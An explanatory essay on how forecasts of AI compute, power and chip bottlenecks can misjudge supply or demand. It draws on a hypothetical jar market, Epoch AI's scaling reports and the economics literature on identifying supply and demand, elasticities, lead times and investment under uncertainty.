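# Supply-side and demand-side errors in arguments about AI progress bottlenecks

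## What a bottleneck claim asserts and how it can go wrong

Developers train AI models of the kind behind ChatGPT by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. The other inputs are electricity, skilled people and a great deal of money. The computing capacity used to train and run models, usually called "compute", has grown fast. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. Hardly anything grows at that pace for long, so people ask which input will run short first.

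A bottleneck claim is a claim that one input will hold AI progress below some level by some date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats three courses to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short; continue at current rates; or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. People who consider the last course disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A hard limit on chips or power would slow a takeoff, so most forecasts of takeoff speed contain a bottleneck claim.

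Production of an input can stay flat for years because producers can't make more or because buyers don't want more. Forecasters who claim a bottleneck usually cite flat production and conclude that producers can't make more. Some people argue that American electricity production stayed flat because buyers didn't want more, and the same may be true of a period of flat investment at the chipmaker TSMC. A simple hypothetical market shows the difference.

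### A market for jars

On an imaginary island, a few hundred beekeepers buy their jars from one glassworks. For ten years they have bought 1,000 jars a month at $1 each, and the glassworks' single furnace could make 1,200. Demand is the quantity buyers want at a given price, and supply is the quantity producers will deliver at a given price, so "demand is 1,000 jars" is shorthand for 1,000 jars at $1. The beekeepers want jars only because other people want honey, which economists call derived demand. Nearly all demand for AI's inputs is derived. For example, a developer wants electricity because customers want what the models do.

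Then a supermarket on the mainland starts to buy the island's honey. At $1 the beekeepers would now buy 2,200 jars a month. The glassworks can make only 1,200, even with its furnace running through the night, so the price rises to $1.50, at which the beekeepers want only 1,200. The owner orders a second furnace, which produces its first jar eighteen months later. That delay is the lead time. The works can then make 2,400 jars a month, and the price settles at $1.10, which covers the cost of the new furnace. At that price the beekeepers want 2,000 jars a month.

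How much the island's supply of jars responds to price depends on the period considered. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent, over a stated period. In the first months, a price rise of 50 percent brought 20 percent more jars, an elasticity of 0.4. Two years on, the same works under the same owner was making twice its old output at a price only 10 percent above the old one, an elasticity of 10. Neither number could be inferred from the ten years of flat sales, because nobody in that time had asked for more than 1,200 jars.

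According to Macmillan's textbook section *The Elasticity of Supply*, the elasticity depends mainly on how quickly the cost per unit rises as output expands. Supply is also more elastic over longer periods, because producers have time to build new plants. The best Scotch whisky spends ten years or more in the barrel, so a higher price today brings no more of it for at least a decade. Supply to a local market is more elastic than supply to the whole world. The world's oil output responds weakly to price, but if people move to Austin, Texas, sellers ship more oil there. Similarly, one AI company can often get more chips by outbidding another, but this doesn't increase the world's supply.

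During the eighteen months of waiting, the furnace was the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output now. More of the other inputs, such as sand, would have done little. Before the supermarket came, no input was binding, and a second furnace would have gone unused. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) built a method for choosing economic reforms around this idea. They rank obstacles by how much a country would gain from easing each one slightly. This order can differ greatly from how large the obstacles look. They point out that lifting even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the country has enough savings but lacks investment demand. By the same reasoning, a slow permit system for power stations does little harm in a decade when nobody wants to build one, but may do a great deal of harm in the next decade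 if demand for them rises.

### Two forecasts in one

Anyone who predicts a bottleneck is forecasting both how much buyers will want at some date and price and how much producers can deliver by then. People often state only one of these forecasts.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is a useful exception because it estimates supply and demand separately, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, running a large open model, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. That capacity was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. It put demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing roughly tenfold a year. The two ranges already overlap, and if both trends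 held, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

The supply figure deserves more trust than the demand figure. The supply figure comes from chip sales and a model of the hardware that Epoch AI calibrated on 111 benchmark runs. The demand figure relies on token totals from Google and on an extrapolation from heavy users, engineers at Apple and staff at Meta, to software engineers everywhere. Epoch AI itself calls the demand estimates highly uncertain.

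Each half can go wrong in either direction, which gives four combinations. A supply-side error is misjudging how far producers can expand output in the time available, and a demand-side error is misjudging how much buyers will want at a given price. These are descriptive labels, not standard terms, and economists are likely to associate "supply-side" with tax cuts.

| | Demand judged too low | Demand judged too high |
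|---|---|---|
| **Supply judged too low** | The errors offset each other; the market grows larger than forecast | False alarm: the predicted shortage does not arrive |
| **Supply judged too high** | Missed shortage: buyers want more than producers can deliver | The errors offset each other; the market stays smaller than forecast |

Suppose that someone on the island, in the month of the supermarket's first order, forecasts the jar market two years ahead at a price of $1.10. Buyers will in fact want 2,000 jars a month by then, and the island will be able to make 2,400. The forecaster assumes after ten flat years that the island can make at most 1,200, believes the supermarket's boasts, and expects demand of 3,000. The forecaster therefore predicts a shortage of 1,800 jars a month that never comes. Now suppose instead that the second furnace cracks in shipping, so the works can still make only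 1,200 jars a month two years later. A forecaster who expected the island to be able to make 2,400 jars and buyers to want only 1,500 would have predicted a glut and missed a shortage of 800 jars a month.

A single large error can make the verdict wrong. A forecaster who correctly predicts demand of 2,000 but expects supply to reach no more than 1,200 will predict a shortage that doesn't happen. Two errors in the same direction can produce a correct verdict by luck. Someone who expects supply of 1,200 and demand of 1,000 correctly predicts no shortage, even though the market turns out to be twice as large as they expected. This hardly matters for jars, but it matters for AI because progress depends on how much compute developers actually get, and a forecaster who correctly predicts no shortage can still badly underestimate that amount.

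### What makes a claim testable

No event could refute the claim that "power will be the bottleneck" until its author specifies five things.

A bottleneck claim needs to say how many gigawatts, chips or tokens will be available and what level that falls short of. It also needs a place, since northern Virginia can have a shortage while Texas has plenty. It needs a date because the same industry can be almost unable to expand output in six months but able to expand it greatly in five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about half a year for buying tens of thousands of AI chips and four to five years for building a new cutting-edge chip factory.

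People who claim a bottleneck most often leave out the price. At a high enough price, some buyers drop out and some producers find ways to make more, so every shortage is a shortage at some price. The price buyers pay may not reflect the whole shortage, so a claim about price also has to allow for people who pay the same and get less. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 percent that year. Over the same period, some customers faced rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic telling subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours.

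The last part of a bottleneck claim, and the one most people care about, is the effect on AI progress. Progress can continue when an input runs short, because developers may switch to another input or learn to use less of the scarce one. A claim that only describes the shortage is therefore incomplete.

Even careful forecasting questions tend to cover only some of the five. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 1e27, a one followed by 27 zeros, is about twice the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. The question gives an exact quantity and date, and it counts models trained anywhere. But nobody could tell from a "no" whether chips had run short or developers had preferred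 to use their compute for something else.

### Epoch AI's 2024 report as a worked case

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could technically keep growing at that rate to the end of the decade. It considered four possible constraints separately and estimated the largest training run each would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Main basis of the estimate |
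|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | Growth projections for US data centers |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Expansion plans for chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Stock of text, images and video on the internet |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | Minimum time for each batch of data to pass through the model |

Considering all four constraints together, Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and almost exactly what the fourfold trend would produce. Epoch AI expected that power would likely be the first limit and chips the second.

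Epoch AI estimated how much power a developer would want for a training run in 2030, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI also expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

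To estimate how much power a developer could get, Epoch AI assumed that total US data-center capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from about 40 gigawatts to some 90 in 2030. Uses other than AI would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might devote 26 percent of that, or about 8 gigawatts, to a single run. The central estimates were therefore 6 gigawatts of demand and 8 of supply, a small margin given how uncertain they are. Epoch AI thought any growth rate from 10 to 30 percent was achievable, and subtracting the same 60 gigawatts leaves AI about 11 gigawatts at the bottom of that range and over 130 at the top.

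The 15 percent figure came largely from utilities' and analysts' projections of data center growth, which depends on customer demand as well as on what could be built. Epoch AI wrote that it was using projections of actual growth to stand in for feasible growth, and that the result was "arguably conservative". In the terms of the table of errors, it knowingly leaned towards judging supply too low.

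Of the five requirements, the report handles quantity and date well. The place varies by constraint, since the power estimate covers the United States and the chip estimate covers the world. The price is mostly missing. Epoch AI did calculate that powering a run from newly built gas plants would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030, and it thought that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get far more electricity. But because grid connections are slow and transformers are scarce, it assumed that supply would not exceed existing forecasts. As for the effect on progress, it expected an advance comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if developers chose to pursue it.

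That "if" matters because the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI discussed the possible payoff only briefly and said a full analysis of investment decisions was out of scope. It forecast supply and compared that forecast with an extrapolated trend, so people who cite it as a prediction that a 2e29 FLOP training run *will* happen are adding their own demand forecast.

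The successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in 2025, made demand central, naming continued investment as the largest uncertainty for compute growth. It also changed the method, assuming that each trend continues unless there is a clear reason for it to stop and treating physical limits as possible reasons. On that basis, it projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP and 10 gigawatts, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI also added forecasts of what the resulting models could do in software engineering, mathematics, biology and weather prediction, since those abilities would bring in the money.

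The new figures expose a demand-side error in the 2024 report, which examined in detail how much electricity the grid could provide but underestimated how much a training run would draw. The report estimated that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need 6 gigawatts, while the new estimate is 10 gigawatts for half that compute. Most of the difference seems to come from the 2024 assumption that training runs would become three times as long. By 2025, they had reportedly settled at around two months. Without the longer runs, the 2024 arithmetic gives about 17 gigawatts for 2e29 FLOP and between 8 and 9 for half that, which is close to the new estimate.

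Adding investment to the analysis did not settle whether there would be enough demand. *AI in 2030* bases its case that developers will pay mainly on their revenues, which had been growing two- to threefold a year and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to match the spending. Extending the trend is a reasonable default, but past revenues depended on both what buyers wanted and what producers could deliver, so the trend doesn't show which would fail first if growth slowed.

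## Telling low demand from an inability to expand

Sales quantities alone can't show whether buyers or producers held sales down. Economists use the term "identification problem" for the task of using market data to estimate supply and demand separately. A well-known early case was a mistake about pig iron.

In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore compared yearly changes in the price and output of pig iron and found that they rose and fell together. He announced a new kind of demand curve, on which a higher price goes with larger sales. Philip Wright, reviewing Moore's book a year later, explained that Moore had mistaken a supply curve for a demand curve. Rainfall affected harvests, and harvests affected business conditions. When business improved, demand for iron rose, which pushed output and price up along an ordinary supply curve. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental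 variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) retells the episode and includes Wright's warning that iron makers who quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed.

Wright's point took up less than a page, and *Who Invented IV Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) reports that economists largely overlooked it. Elmer Working made the problem widely known. His paper *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (1927) argued that the curve a statistician gets from market data depends on how much demand and supply each shift. If only supply shifts, the observed points trace out the demand curve, and if only demand shifts, they trace out the supply curve. If both shift, the fitted line may have a slope that matches neither curve.

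The supply and demand curves may both stay still. Ten years of flat output at a flat price then give the same single point ten times, and a supply curve of any steepness can pass through one point. Someone who argues from flat output alone has even less evidence than Moore, who also had prices.

### Two curves and three industries

A small model shows what prices add. Let q be the natural logarithm of output and p the natural logarithm of the real price, both measured relative to their levels in a starting year, so both begin at zero. A small change in either is close to a percentage change, so an increase of 0.05 means about 5 percent more. Larger changes compound, so an increase of 0.5 means about 65 percent more, and an increase of 1.0 means about 2.7 times as much.

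Supply: q = e·p + s

Demand: q = −d·p + z

Here e is the elasticity of supply, and d is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. The term z stands for everything except price that changes what buyers want, such as the supermarket's arrival in the jar market. The term s stands for everything except price that changes what producers will deliver, such as a new technique or a stricter permit rule. The price settles where the two quantities are equal, which gives

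p = (z − s)/(e + d)

q = (e·z + d·s)/(e + d)

Take two industries in which nothing shifts supply (s = 0). In the first, demand never shifts. In the second, z rises by 0.05 a year, producers can't increase output at any price (e = 0), and d is 0.5. After ten years z is 0.5, so p = 0.5/0.5 = 1 and q = 0.

| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, both industries | 100 | 100 | 100 |
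| Real price, first industry | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Real price, second industry | 100 | 165 | 272 |
| What buyers in the second industry would take at the old price | 100 | 128 | 165 |

The output figures are identical, but the prices are very different. Setting q = 0 in the model's demand equation gives p = z/d, so whenever output is flat, the price rises only if demand has risen.

Even with price data, we can't always tell why output stayed flat. Suppose that in a third industry demand grows exactly as in the second, but producers respond to price, with e = 0.5. Over the same ten years regulators tighten the rules, until at the old price producers would deliver 39 percent less than before (s = −0.5). Then p = (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and q = (0.25 − 0.25)/1 = 0. The third industry has the same flat output and the same price increase as the second. But if regulators reversed the tightening,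 the third industry's output would rise by 28 percent, whereas the second industry would still have no way to expand.

### What a period of low demand leaves open

In the first industry, z and s are both zero, so p and q are zero whatever e is. The record would be the same whether producers could have doubled their output within a year or could never have added a unit. Showing that demand was low therefore removes the evidence that producers were unable to expand, but it doesn't prove that they were able to.

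People who rebut a bottleneck claim can easily overcorrect. Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that an industry can't expand quickly, and moves to 80 percent after seeing ten years of flat output. If they then learn that nobody wanted more, they should go back to 50 percent. Dropping to 20 percent would treat low demand as evidence that the industry can expand quickly, when its ability to do so was never tested.

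To tell whether producers can expand, we need an episode in which demand jumped. If s stays at zero while z rises, output changes by e·z/(e + d) and the price by z/(e + d). Dividing the change in output by the change in price gives e. The size of the jump cancels out, so we only need to know how much output and price changed. The supermarket's order was a jump of this kind, because it raised the demand for jars without changing what it cost to make one.

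In real markets, supply usually shifts at the same time as demand. Wright published a remedy in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs for animal and vegetable oils. He looked for an outside factor that affects demand without affecting producers' costs, and compared how output and price move, on average, when that factor moves. Economists now call such a factor an instrumental variable. Wright applied the method to butter and flaxseed, and Stock and Trebbi think his outside factor for demand was probably the price of a substitute. Abbring and colleagues explain that the method works only if the factor moves the price. It therefore can't be used for a decade in which demand doesn't change, because the calculation would be zero divided by zero.

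A jump in demand can still mislead us about producers' ability to expand. A three-month surge shows only what they can do in three months. In a war, governments raise the demand for steel and also direct labour and materials to the mills, so s moves together with z. The wartime response therefore overstates what the same mills would do for a private buyer offering the same price.

When the historical record contains no clean jump, an analyst may still be able to narrow the range of possible slopes. *Bounds on a Slope from Size Restrictions on Economic Shocks* (Petterson, Seim and Shapiro) shows how to do this by judging how large the hidden shifts could plausibly have been, with the grain market as its main example. In the model above, flat output and a price of p = 1 imply that e = −s. An analyst who is confident that nothing worsened supply by more than 0.2 over the decade can conclude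 that e is at most 0.2. If the price was also flat, the same reasoning puts no limit on e.

### Signs beyond the output figures

Most arguments about bottlenecks have to rely on indirect signs. The table gives the usual interpretation of six such signs when output is flat.

| Sign | If buyers wanted no more | If producers could not expand |
|---|---|---|
| Real price | Flat or falling | Rising |
| Price against the cost of one more unit | No higher than the cost of output from a new plant | Well above it for years |
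| Idle capacity | Plenty | Little or none |
| Queues and rationing | Producers fill orders promptly | Long waits or limits on each customer |
| Producers' margins | Ordinary or thin | High for years |
| Cancelled orders | Common, and nobody takes the freed place | Rare, or the next buyer takes the place at once |

The real price is the best single sign because p = z/d, but that result assumes the price is free to move. Where a regulator sets the price, it may stay flat through a severe shortage or rise when there is none. Shapiro (2022), in *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation*, notes that American health-care prices are sensitive to the rates the government sets for its Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes. American electricity prices are also partly regulated. Long contracts can make the average price misleading too. If most buyers still pay what they agreed to three years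 ago, the average may barely change while a new buyer pays double, so prices in newly signed contracts are a better guide. A price can also jump because buyers fear a shortage that hasn't arrived. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, attributes the spike in oil prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 almost entirely to such fear.

Comparing the price with the cost of one more unit helps to distinguish the second industry from the third. Price and cost rise together when rules or materials make a product more expensive to produce, but the price rises above the cost when something stops producers from expanding, as it has for housing in some expensive cities. The relevant cost is usually the cost of producing in a new plant, including the cost of building it. Jars sold for $1 before the supermarket came, and a new furnace only paid for itself at $1.10, so the owner had no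 reason to build one, even if it would have been easy. A gap between price and cost doesn't prove that producers are unable to expand, because a producer without competitors may choose to limit output. A shortage can also exist without a visible gap if the accounts include the price of the scarce thing itself. For example, a builder who pays a fortune for one of the few sites with a permit will report high costs and a modest profit, because the shortage has raised the price of the site.

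Idle capacity is good evidence that buyers wanted no more than they were getting. Kilian describes how this works in shipping. When trade is slack, owners can bring idle ships back into service or sail faster, so a small rise in freight rates brings a lot more transport. Once every ship is running at full speed, higher demand raises only the rates until shipyards deliver new vessels, often after the boom has passed. But idle capacity shows only that producers could have expanded output by the idle amount. The glassworks could have made 200 more jars a month at any time in its flat decade, but that doesn't show whether it could have got a second furnace. National averages can also mislead, because a country may have plenty of spare power stations while one region, cut off by weak transmission lines, has none. Full use of capacity can wrongly suggest that an industry is unable to expand. An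 industry that closed plants during years of weak demand may run the remaining ones at full capacity and still be able to build more.

Queues and rationing are most useful as evidence of a shortage where prices are slow to move, because a shortage that doesn't raise the price has to appear in some other way. The main problem is that buyers can inflate queues by placing duplicate orders. A beekeeper who needs 100 jars and fears a long wait may order 100 from each of three glassworks and keep whichever delivery comes first, so the orders total 300 jars. The easier it is to join a queue, the less reliable its length is as a measure of demand, so an order is much better evidence if the buyer loses a deposit by withdrawing. Rationing at peak hours, like the limits Anthropic set for its subscribers, is evidence of a shortage only at those hours.

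Producers' margins can show where in a chain of suppliers the shortage lies. If furnaces are scarce, the glassworks earns unusually high profits. If the shortage is of sand, those profits go to the sand merchant, and the glassworks may earn less than usual even though it can't fill its orders. Margins mislead for some of the same reasons as prices. A producer tied to old contracts may earn nothing extra during a shortage while resellers profit from the higher market price, and a firm with a strong brand or a patent may earn high margins despite plenty of spare capacity in its market.

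A wave of cancelled orders often means that the earlier queue contained duplicates or that buyers had overestimated their own sales. But some buyers cancel because they are tired of waiting, in which case the shortage caused the cancellation. The cancellations are usually less informative than what happens next. If another customer takes the place in the queue at the same price, demand was still there, but if the producer has to cut the price or leave the production line idle, demand had fallen short.

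None of the six signs is decisive alone, and they are not independent, since a single long contract can keep both the price and the margin flat. They indicate only whether demand was pressing on supply at the time, so even if all six point to low demand, the elasticity of supply remains unknown.

### Oil and inflation

Economists have built statistical methods to separate supply from demand where they have long monthly records. Kilian used three monthly series from 1973 to 2007: world oil production, the real price of oil, and an index of global economic activity based on the cost of shipping dry cargo such as grain, coal and iron ore. The method predicts each series from the previous two years of all three, then examines the prediction errors.

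To assign the surprises to causes, Kilian assumed that oil producers don't respond to demand within the same month (e is zero for one month). Any surprise in production must then be a supply shock. A surprise in global activity that oil supply doesn't explain counts as a shock to demand for all industrial commodities. Any remaining surprise in the oil price counts as a shock to demand for oil specifically, which Kilian interprets mainly as buyers insuring themselves against future shortages.

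In this analysis, supply disruptions had only small, temporary effects on the oil price, partly because producers elsewhere made up some of the loss. Total output held up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, because other countries more than replaced what Iran cut. Kilian attributes the price rise of 1979 and 1980 mainly to a booming world economy and fear about future supply, and the long climb after 2002 almost entirely to global growth, though many people had attributed both to supply.

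The results depend on the assumption that producers don't respond to demand within the first month. If they do, the method will count some of the oil produced in response to demand as an unrelated increase in supply. Kilian defends the assumption on the grounds that changing output is costly and that the Saudi state oil company forecast demand only once a year, but the method can't test it. The results also depend on how demand is measured. When Kilian replaced the shipping index with industrial production in the OECD's rich countries, which leaves out China and India, the model attributed much of the price rise after 2002 to fear of shortage instead of global growth. Ryan and Michieka (2024), a replication with the same title, found more support for Kilian's conclusions in newer data. This suggests that the conclusions don't depend on the choice of years, but it is weaker evidence for the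 assumptions that the two studies share.

Shapiro studied American inflation using a weaker assumption, that supply curves slope up and demand curves slope down. A rise in z then raises both price and quantity, while a rise in s lowers the price and raises the quantity. Shapiro split consumer spending into 136 categories, such as air travel, and predicted each one's price and quantity from the previous twelve months. A category's inflation in a given month counted as demand-driven if price and quantity were both above or both below their predictions, and as supply-driven if one was above and the other below. Adding up the categories, weighted by their share of spending, divides inflation in the whole economy into demand-driven and supply-driven parts. As a check, Shapiro looked at unexpected tightening by the central bank, which should work through demand, and found that it lowered the demand-driven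 part.

The signs of the surprises show the direction of the dominant shock but not its size. If price and quantity both jump, demand must have risen, but supply may also have moved either way. The method is weakest when e is zero, which is the case that matters most for bottlenecks. A surge in demand then raises the price but not the quantity, so the quantity surprise is close to zero and small measurement errors determine the label. Shapiro partly addressed this by marking categories with near-zero surprises as ambiguous, which changed the overall results little. But those ambiguous months may be the important ones for judging whether a particular industry can expand.

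Read (2024), in *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation*, asked how much the signs of the slopes can establish by themselves. Read calculated every split between supply and demand that fitted the data, rather than choosing one. Supply shocks had added between 1.3 and 3.4 percentage points to a broad measure of annual American inflation in mid-2022, a range too wide to settle whether supply or demand had contributed more. For most categories of spending, the ranges were even wider. Read also showed that when price and quantity surprises move strongly in opposite directions, they trace out the demand curve, and any supply curve from vertical to horizontal fits them equally well. Data from a decade of flat demand are likewise compatible with every value of e.

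Published estimates differ about as much as one would expect from Read's ranges. The San Francisco Fed's *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022), an early use of Shapiro's method, attributed about half of the run-up in inflation to supply and a third to demand. Beckworth and Horan (2025) used a different method and measured inflation in excess of a benchmark. They attributed more than 60 percent of the excess in 2021 and more than 85 percent in 2022 to demand. Economists disagree about the split for the American economy even with decades of monthly prices and quantities, so a confident split for AI chips or transformers deserves some suspicion.

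Both methods also use monthly surprises, whereas a bottleneck claim is usually about a period of years. Shapiro deliberately removed slow trends, which would include ten years of flat output. Kilian assumed that oil supply is fixed within a month, which is compatible with almost any elasticity over five years. In Kilian's own estimates, an unexpected rise in global demand increased oil output after about half a year.

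## Estimating how fast supply can grow

For longer periods, economists can use annual records, which go back more than half a century for some metals and to 1879 for copper. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022) used these records in *Energy Transition Metals* to estimate how much output rises after a surge in demand for one metal raises its price by 10 percent.

| Metal | Rise in output, same year | Rise in output after 20 years |
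|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Nickel | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Cobalt | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Lithium | 12.5% | 20.1% |

The response roughly doubles over twenty years. The model doesn't keep the price high for that whole period, so a lasting price increase might produce a larger response.

Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, followed 318 mines from 2000 to 2019 and found an elasticity of about 0.5 both one year and five years after a price rise. The figure probably stayed the same because they tracked individual mines. Much of the longer-term response comes from mines that open because the price rose, and these have no earlier output to compare.

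These elasticities describe expansions under past conditions. For an industry that has never faced a large jump in demand, a forecaster has to work out what producers could do to increase output and how long each step would take.

### Five ways to deliver more

Producers can respond to higher demand in five main ways. The times below are rough guides.

| Response | Time before output rises | What usually ends it |
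|---|---|---|
| Run the existing plant harder | Days to months | Machines and staff reach full use |
| Divert output from other buyers | Weeks to months | Other buyers have little left to give up |
| Extend the plant | Months to two years | The site runs out of space, power or permits |
| Build a new plant | Two to five years | Equipment makers' order books fill up |
| Expand the equipment makers | Their own building time plus that of the plants they supply | Materials or skilled staff run short |

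Producers can raise output more by running plants harder when they have idle capacity. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2022), in *Convex Supply Curves*, found that industries with plenty of idle capacity raised output twice as much after a jump in demand as industries near their limit. But the limit can rise. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied American aircraft plants in the Second World War and found that surging orders raised productivity mainly at the plants with the tightest capacity. These plants improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Wartime mobilisation helped all the plants, so it doesn't easily explain why the busiest ones improved most. However, a private buyer can't promise orders on the scale of a government at war.

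Diversion increases the supply to one group of buyers without increasing the total. Suppose AI companies buy a share a of some input. As before, e is the elasticity of total supply, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of supply to AI companies is then

(e + (1 − a)·d)/a

If e is 0.1 and d is 0.5, this comes to 11.5 when AI companies buy 5 percent of the input, but only 0.7 when they buy half. A small buyer can therefore grow quickly for years in a market that barely expands, until its share is large and further growth becomes very expensive. Diversion can also help meet demand until new capacity arrives. According to the OECD, production of COVID-19 vaccines displaced exports of other vaccines from the European Union and some other producers only temporarily.

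New plants take longer. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used press reports to estimate an average construction lead time of about two years in most industries. *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2025) found that American commercial buildings spent about a year and a half in planning before construction, which took roughly as long. Construction responded faster to rising property prices in cities with more projects already in planning.

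Glancy and colleagues found that developers abandoned nearly half of the projects in planning but finished over 99 percent of those they started building. Koeva Brooks found that only 9 percent of firms delayed or abandoned their plants, but those firms had already announced that they intended to build, whereas Glancy and colleagues also counted projects that had not yet hired an architect. The share of "planned capacity" that gets built can therefore vary widely depending on how early projects are added to the list.

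An average building time also doesn't show how long the slowest projects take. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) found that large Indian projects had a median building time of 2.5 years, but one in ten took ten years or more. A project that was 1 percent larger took 0.18 percent longer, which implies that a project ten times as large takes about 50 percent longer.

Builders can partly choose how long a project takes. The American government sped up construction of the Pentagon by keeping workers on site around the clock, and the cost rose from a planned $35 million to $63 million. Fernandes and Rigato found that Indian firms hit by a credit squeeze started fewer new projects but finished existing ones faster, to get the income sooner. Lead times from a decade of weak demand may therefore overestimate how long construction will take when buyers will pay heavily for speed.

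### Finding the slowest step

The glassworks took eighteen months to get its second furnace into production. Suppose the permit took three months, delivery of the furnace twelve, and installation and testing three more. Builders put up the new hall in eight months while the furnace was on order. Faster delivery of the furnace would have started production sooner, but finishing the hall earlier would not have. A project's lead time is the total time for the steps that must follow one another, counting only the longest where steps can run side by side.

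That gives the lead time for one firm. If twenty glassworks order furnaces at once and the furnace maker can build only ten a year, half of them will wait about a year longer. The furnace maker can expand too, but that has its own lead time. A forecaster who assumes the whole industry can expand as quickly as one company did will overestimate supply.

The slowest step also limits how much an industry can make. If each unit of output needs r units of an input and K units are available, output can't exceed K/r. The maximum output is the smallest K/r across all inputs, as long as producers can't replace one input with another. For example, if factories have enough machines for 100 million face masks a day but enough filter fabric for only 60 million, they can make 60 million.

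Mask production in 2020 followed this pattern. McMaster University's *The global effort to tackle the coronavirus face-mask shortage* reports that by early March China was making 116 million masks a day, twelve times as many as at the start of February. This increase overstates the growth in capacity because the new year holiday and lockdowns had closed many factories in early February. But firms from other industries, including the iPhone manufacturer Foxconn, started making masks within weeks. The OECD identified specialised filter fabric as the main input bottleneck, and Gereffi (2020) noted that only a limited number of companies worldwide made it. An estimate of the world's potential mask output based only on assembly lines would therefore have been too high.

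### Why producers hold back

Producers who could expand may decide not to, because they would bear the loss if demand fell short of expectations. The standard way to calculate how much to supply is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must choose how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* notes that the model can also guide long-term investment in capacity.

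Let m be the profit on a unit sold and c the loss on a unit of capacity that goes unsold. Let F be the probability that demand falls short of capacity. One more unit of capacity earns m with probability 1 − F and loses c with probability F, so it is worth adding as long as m(1 − F) is greater than cF. The producer should therefore build until

F = m/(m + c)

Suppose the furnace maker earns $1 million on each furnace it sells and loses $3 million on each one it has the capacity to make but can't sell. Then F = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the company sets capacity at the 25th percentile of forecast demand. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 200 furnaces a year with a standard deviation of 40, it builds capacity for 173. There is a 75 percent chance that buyers will want more furnaces than it can make, even though its forecast is sound and it could have built a bigger factory. If the standard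 deviation doubles and the centre stays at 200, capacity falls to 146.

Under the same rule, a seller should build or stock more when the profit on a sale exceeds the loss on an unsold unit. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop earns $25 on each Christmas ornament it sells and loses $15 on each one left over, so it should stock enough to have a fairly high chance of leftovers.

The rule assumes a fixed price and a single selling season. In a real shortage the price usually rises, which increases m, and a factory that is idle this year may be needed next year, which reduces c. Both are reasons to build more than the rule implies. A producer with few competitors has a reason to build less, because additional output lowers the price of everything it sells. TSMC, memory makers and gas turbine makers all face a version of this calculation, as do AI companies when they decide how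 much compute to buy.

Many producers can also wait for more information before they invest. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, set out the theory of investments that firms can postpone but can't undo. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent.

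If the firm builds now, it can expect income worth $1,100 in today's money, for a gain of $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, a gain of $850 after the cost of building. The price rises half the time, and the gain comes a year later, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 850/1.1, or about $386, today. The firm should wait, although building now would be profitable.

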